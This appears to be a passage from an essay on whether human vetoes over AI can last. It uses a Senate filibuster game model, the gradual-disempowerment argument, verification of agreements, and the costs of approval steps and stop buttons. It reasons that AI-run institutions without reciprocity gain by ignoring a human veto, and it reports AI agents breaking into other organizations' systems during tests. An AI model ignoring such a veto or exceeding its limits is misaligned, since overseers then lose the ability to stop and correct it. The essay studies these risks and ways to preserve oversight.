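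Some temptation remains even when information is good. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a firm that stops racing cannot start again. When monitoring is very unreliable, the firms may race until disaster is certain. Precise monitoring leads them to stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first.

A developer can retaliate faster than a Senate minority, which must first win an election, but racing in response also exposes the developer to the disaster it fears. In the model with delayed detection, both firms hold back because any departure would lead them to race forever. This threat works partly because each firm eventually sees exactly what the other did. Real companies could misread each other, which would make such an unforgiving threat dangerous. Askell and colleagues also noted that ambiguous agreements leave no clear line between keeping a promise and breaking it.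 A promise to keep people meaningfully involved in decisions would be as open to interpretation as the "extraordinary circumstances" of the Senate's 2005 agreement.

States face the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that one-sided restraint could put a country at a strategic disadvantage, so an agreement may depend on verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but physical access, such as inspections of data centers, could often take their place. Inspectors could probably detect a large training run more easily than the removal of a person from a decision, which may take only a software change. If so, states could police limits on building AI more easily than promises to keep people in charge of it.

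### When power does not alternate

In the model of two parties taking turns in power, a majority keeps the veto if

d·q·(L − g) ≥ (1 − d)·g

where q is the turnover probability, g is the gain from ending the veto, L is the later loss, and d is the discount factor. Now suppose that people hold the veto, and that an institution run largely by AI systems has the power to ignore it. If the institution never expects to need such a veto itself, q is 0 and the condition becomes

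0 ≥ (1 − d)·g

This condition fails for any positive gain, because the institution never suffers the loss L and so L drops out. A very small q helps little. With d = 0.9 and g = 1, L must be at least 12 if q is 0.01, and at least 112 if q is 0.001.

This is an inference by analogy from a simplified model of the Senate. It does not show that AI-run institutions will ever have such power, or that they would gain anything by ignoring people. People still own companies and elect governments, so they can replace those who run an institution even if it uses AI for most of its work. The result applies to a future in which those powers no longer have much effect.

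Among the vetoes discussed earlier, the Sewel convention is the closest real case to a human veto without reciprocity, because Westminster will never need the Scottish Parliament's veto itself. A human veto might survive in the same way, followed as a routine but with the least effect when the stakes are high.

If power does not alternate, the institution will leave the veto in place only if it gains nothing by removing it, is unable to remove it, or would face a penalty larger than the gain. With d = 0.9, a permanent gain of g per period is worth 10g, so a single penalty would have to exceed 10g, while a continuing penalty would have to be at least g in every period.

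### How people could lose their leverage

People impose such a continuing penalty today because businesses need them as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit influence, but much of their influence comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this leverage without any AI system seizing power, because institutions have less reason to respond to what people want as AI replaces human work.

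Their evidence about the present is fairly solid. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Their political evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. The rest of their argument is a forecast. The long stability of labor's share could suggest that AI will change less than they expect, but they answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all thinking.

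Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems more control. Each company may stop requiring human approval only to keep up with its rivals, but together they would reduce people's influence over all of them. Competing states face similar pressure in defense and economic policy.

One remedy can also weaken another. If AI took most jobs, governments could tax its profits and pay people an income. But people would then depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes and so had less to lose by ignoring them. Elections might continue but become less meaningful.

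Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes this argument and a similar one by another author for treating technology as the main force in history. He objects that in these scenarios feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Fear of AI could lead people to organize and change its course long before it made them unnecessary.

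Jedlička is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, and they propose ways to slow the process, but they spend more effort explaining why opposition might fail than working out how it could succeed. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes and protests have most force while employers and governments still need people, so early opposition could secure protections that later opposition could not. Jedlička argues that the future could unfold in more ways than gradual scenarios allow, though he does not predict that people would win such conflicts.

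### Other sources of restraint

The most important difference between AI systems and political parties is that developers can train AI systems to accept an order to stop, whereas nobody designs a party to accept defeat. If that training works, a system gains nothing by resisting the order, so g in the model is zero or less and the condition for keeping the veto holds even when q is 0.

The reply depends on reliable training. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests, which suggests that developers could not yet dependably keep agents within intended limits. The break-ins do not show that those agents would have resisted an order to stop.

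Two papers also offer a little evidence about how AI models approach restraint between rivals. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives AI models a set of strategic dilemmas. In one, a defense minister asks whether to accept verifiable limits on weapons that kill without human confirmation. Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast advised accelerating. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models in a race game like the one with safe and unsafe rounds, and according to its title, they followed extreme policies. Answers to one dilemma and behavior in a stylized game reveal little about real decisions, but they give no reason to assume that AI advice would favor restraint.

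Even perfectly obedient AI systems would not solve the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each system could follow its instructions while companies and governments as a whole drifted away from what people wanted. Obedience also gives more power to whoever issues the orders. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order they think is wrong, and a government that replaced them with obedient machines would remove that human veto.

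Law and technical controls can support a veto without relying on anyone's goodwill. A fine reduces the gain from ignoring people, and control of the hardware may make ignoring them impossible. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in two other industries. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than a similar program among chemical companies, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

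But people have to pass and enforce the laws, so legal protection also depends on their political influence. AI companies can lobby against a rule or move to another country. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be much less effective if only some countries adopt them, and think such limits will "serve mostly as stopgaps". Technical controls need someone able and willing to use them. Still, a stopgap could be valuable if it preserved people's leverage long enough for them to build something stronger.

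The survival of the legislative filibuster is more encouraging, because it shows that a veto can last for years after a majority has learned how to abolish it. Yet much of what protected the filibuster, such as senators' fear of the next majority, may be missing for AI. The Senate also has no rival to replace it if it passes laws slowly, whereas a company that waits for human approval can lose customers to one that doesn't. The filibuster is therefore better evidence about human vetoes over AI where competition is weak, or where a law binds all competitors equally. No human veto over AI has lasted long enough to provide comparable evidence.

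### The dilemma of use

Using a veto can put it at risk. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value is lost by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the limit. Similarly, when Senate minorities filibustered more, they gave majorities more reason to get around the filibuster. But a veto that nobody uses may become a formality, since the people who hold it can lose the habit of looking for reasons to refuse.

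In an invented example, an AI agent asks a person to approve 1,000 actions a month, and each request costs the company $1 in delay. The reviewer refuses ten actions that would each have earned the company $200, so the veto costs $3,000 a month in total. If the reviewer refused nothing, the veto would cost $1,000 a month and would appear to achieve nothing, so managers would still have reason to remove it.

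If each refused action would also have caused $350 of damage to the company, the ten refusals would save it $1,500 before the $1,000 cost of delay, so it would want to keep the veto. If the same damage fell on other people, the veto would still cost the company $3,000. The dilemma is therefore most severe when a veto protects outsiders, unless a law makes the company pay for the harm.

Unlike a requirement for constant approval, a stop button delays nothing until someone presses it, so managers have little reason to remove it in quiet times. But its first serious use may be very expensive, and by then the operator may not know whether the button still works or whether the company will accept the decision to press it.

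Regular tests could reduce that uncertainty. A company could occasionally insert a request that the reviewer ought to refuse, or stop a system for a few minutes at a planned time. These tests would cost little and show whether the reviewer was paying attention and whether the system stopped. They would be weaker evidence of how managers would react to a refusal that blocked a major product launch.
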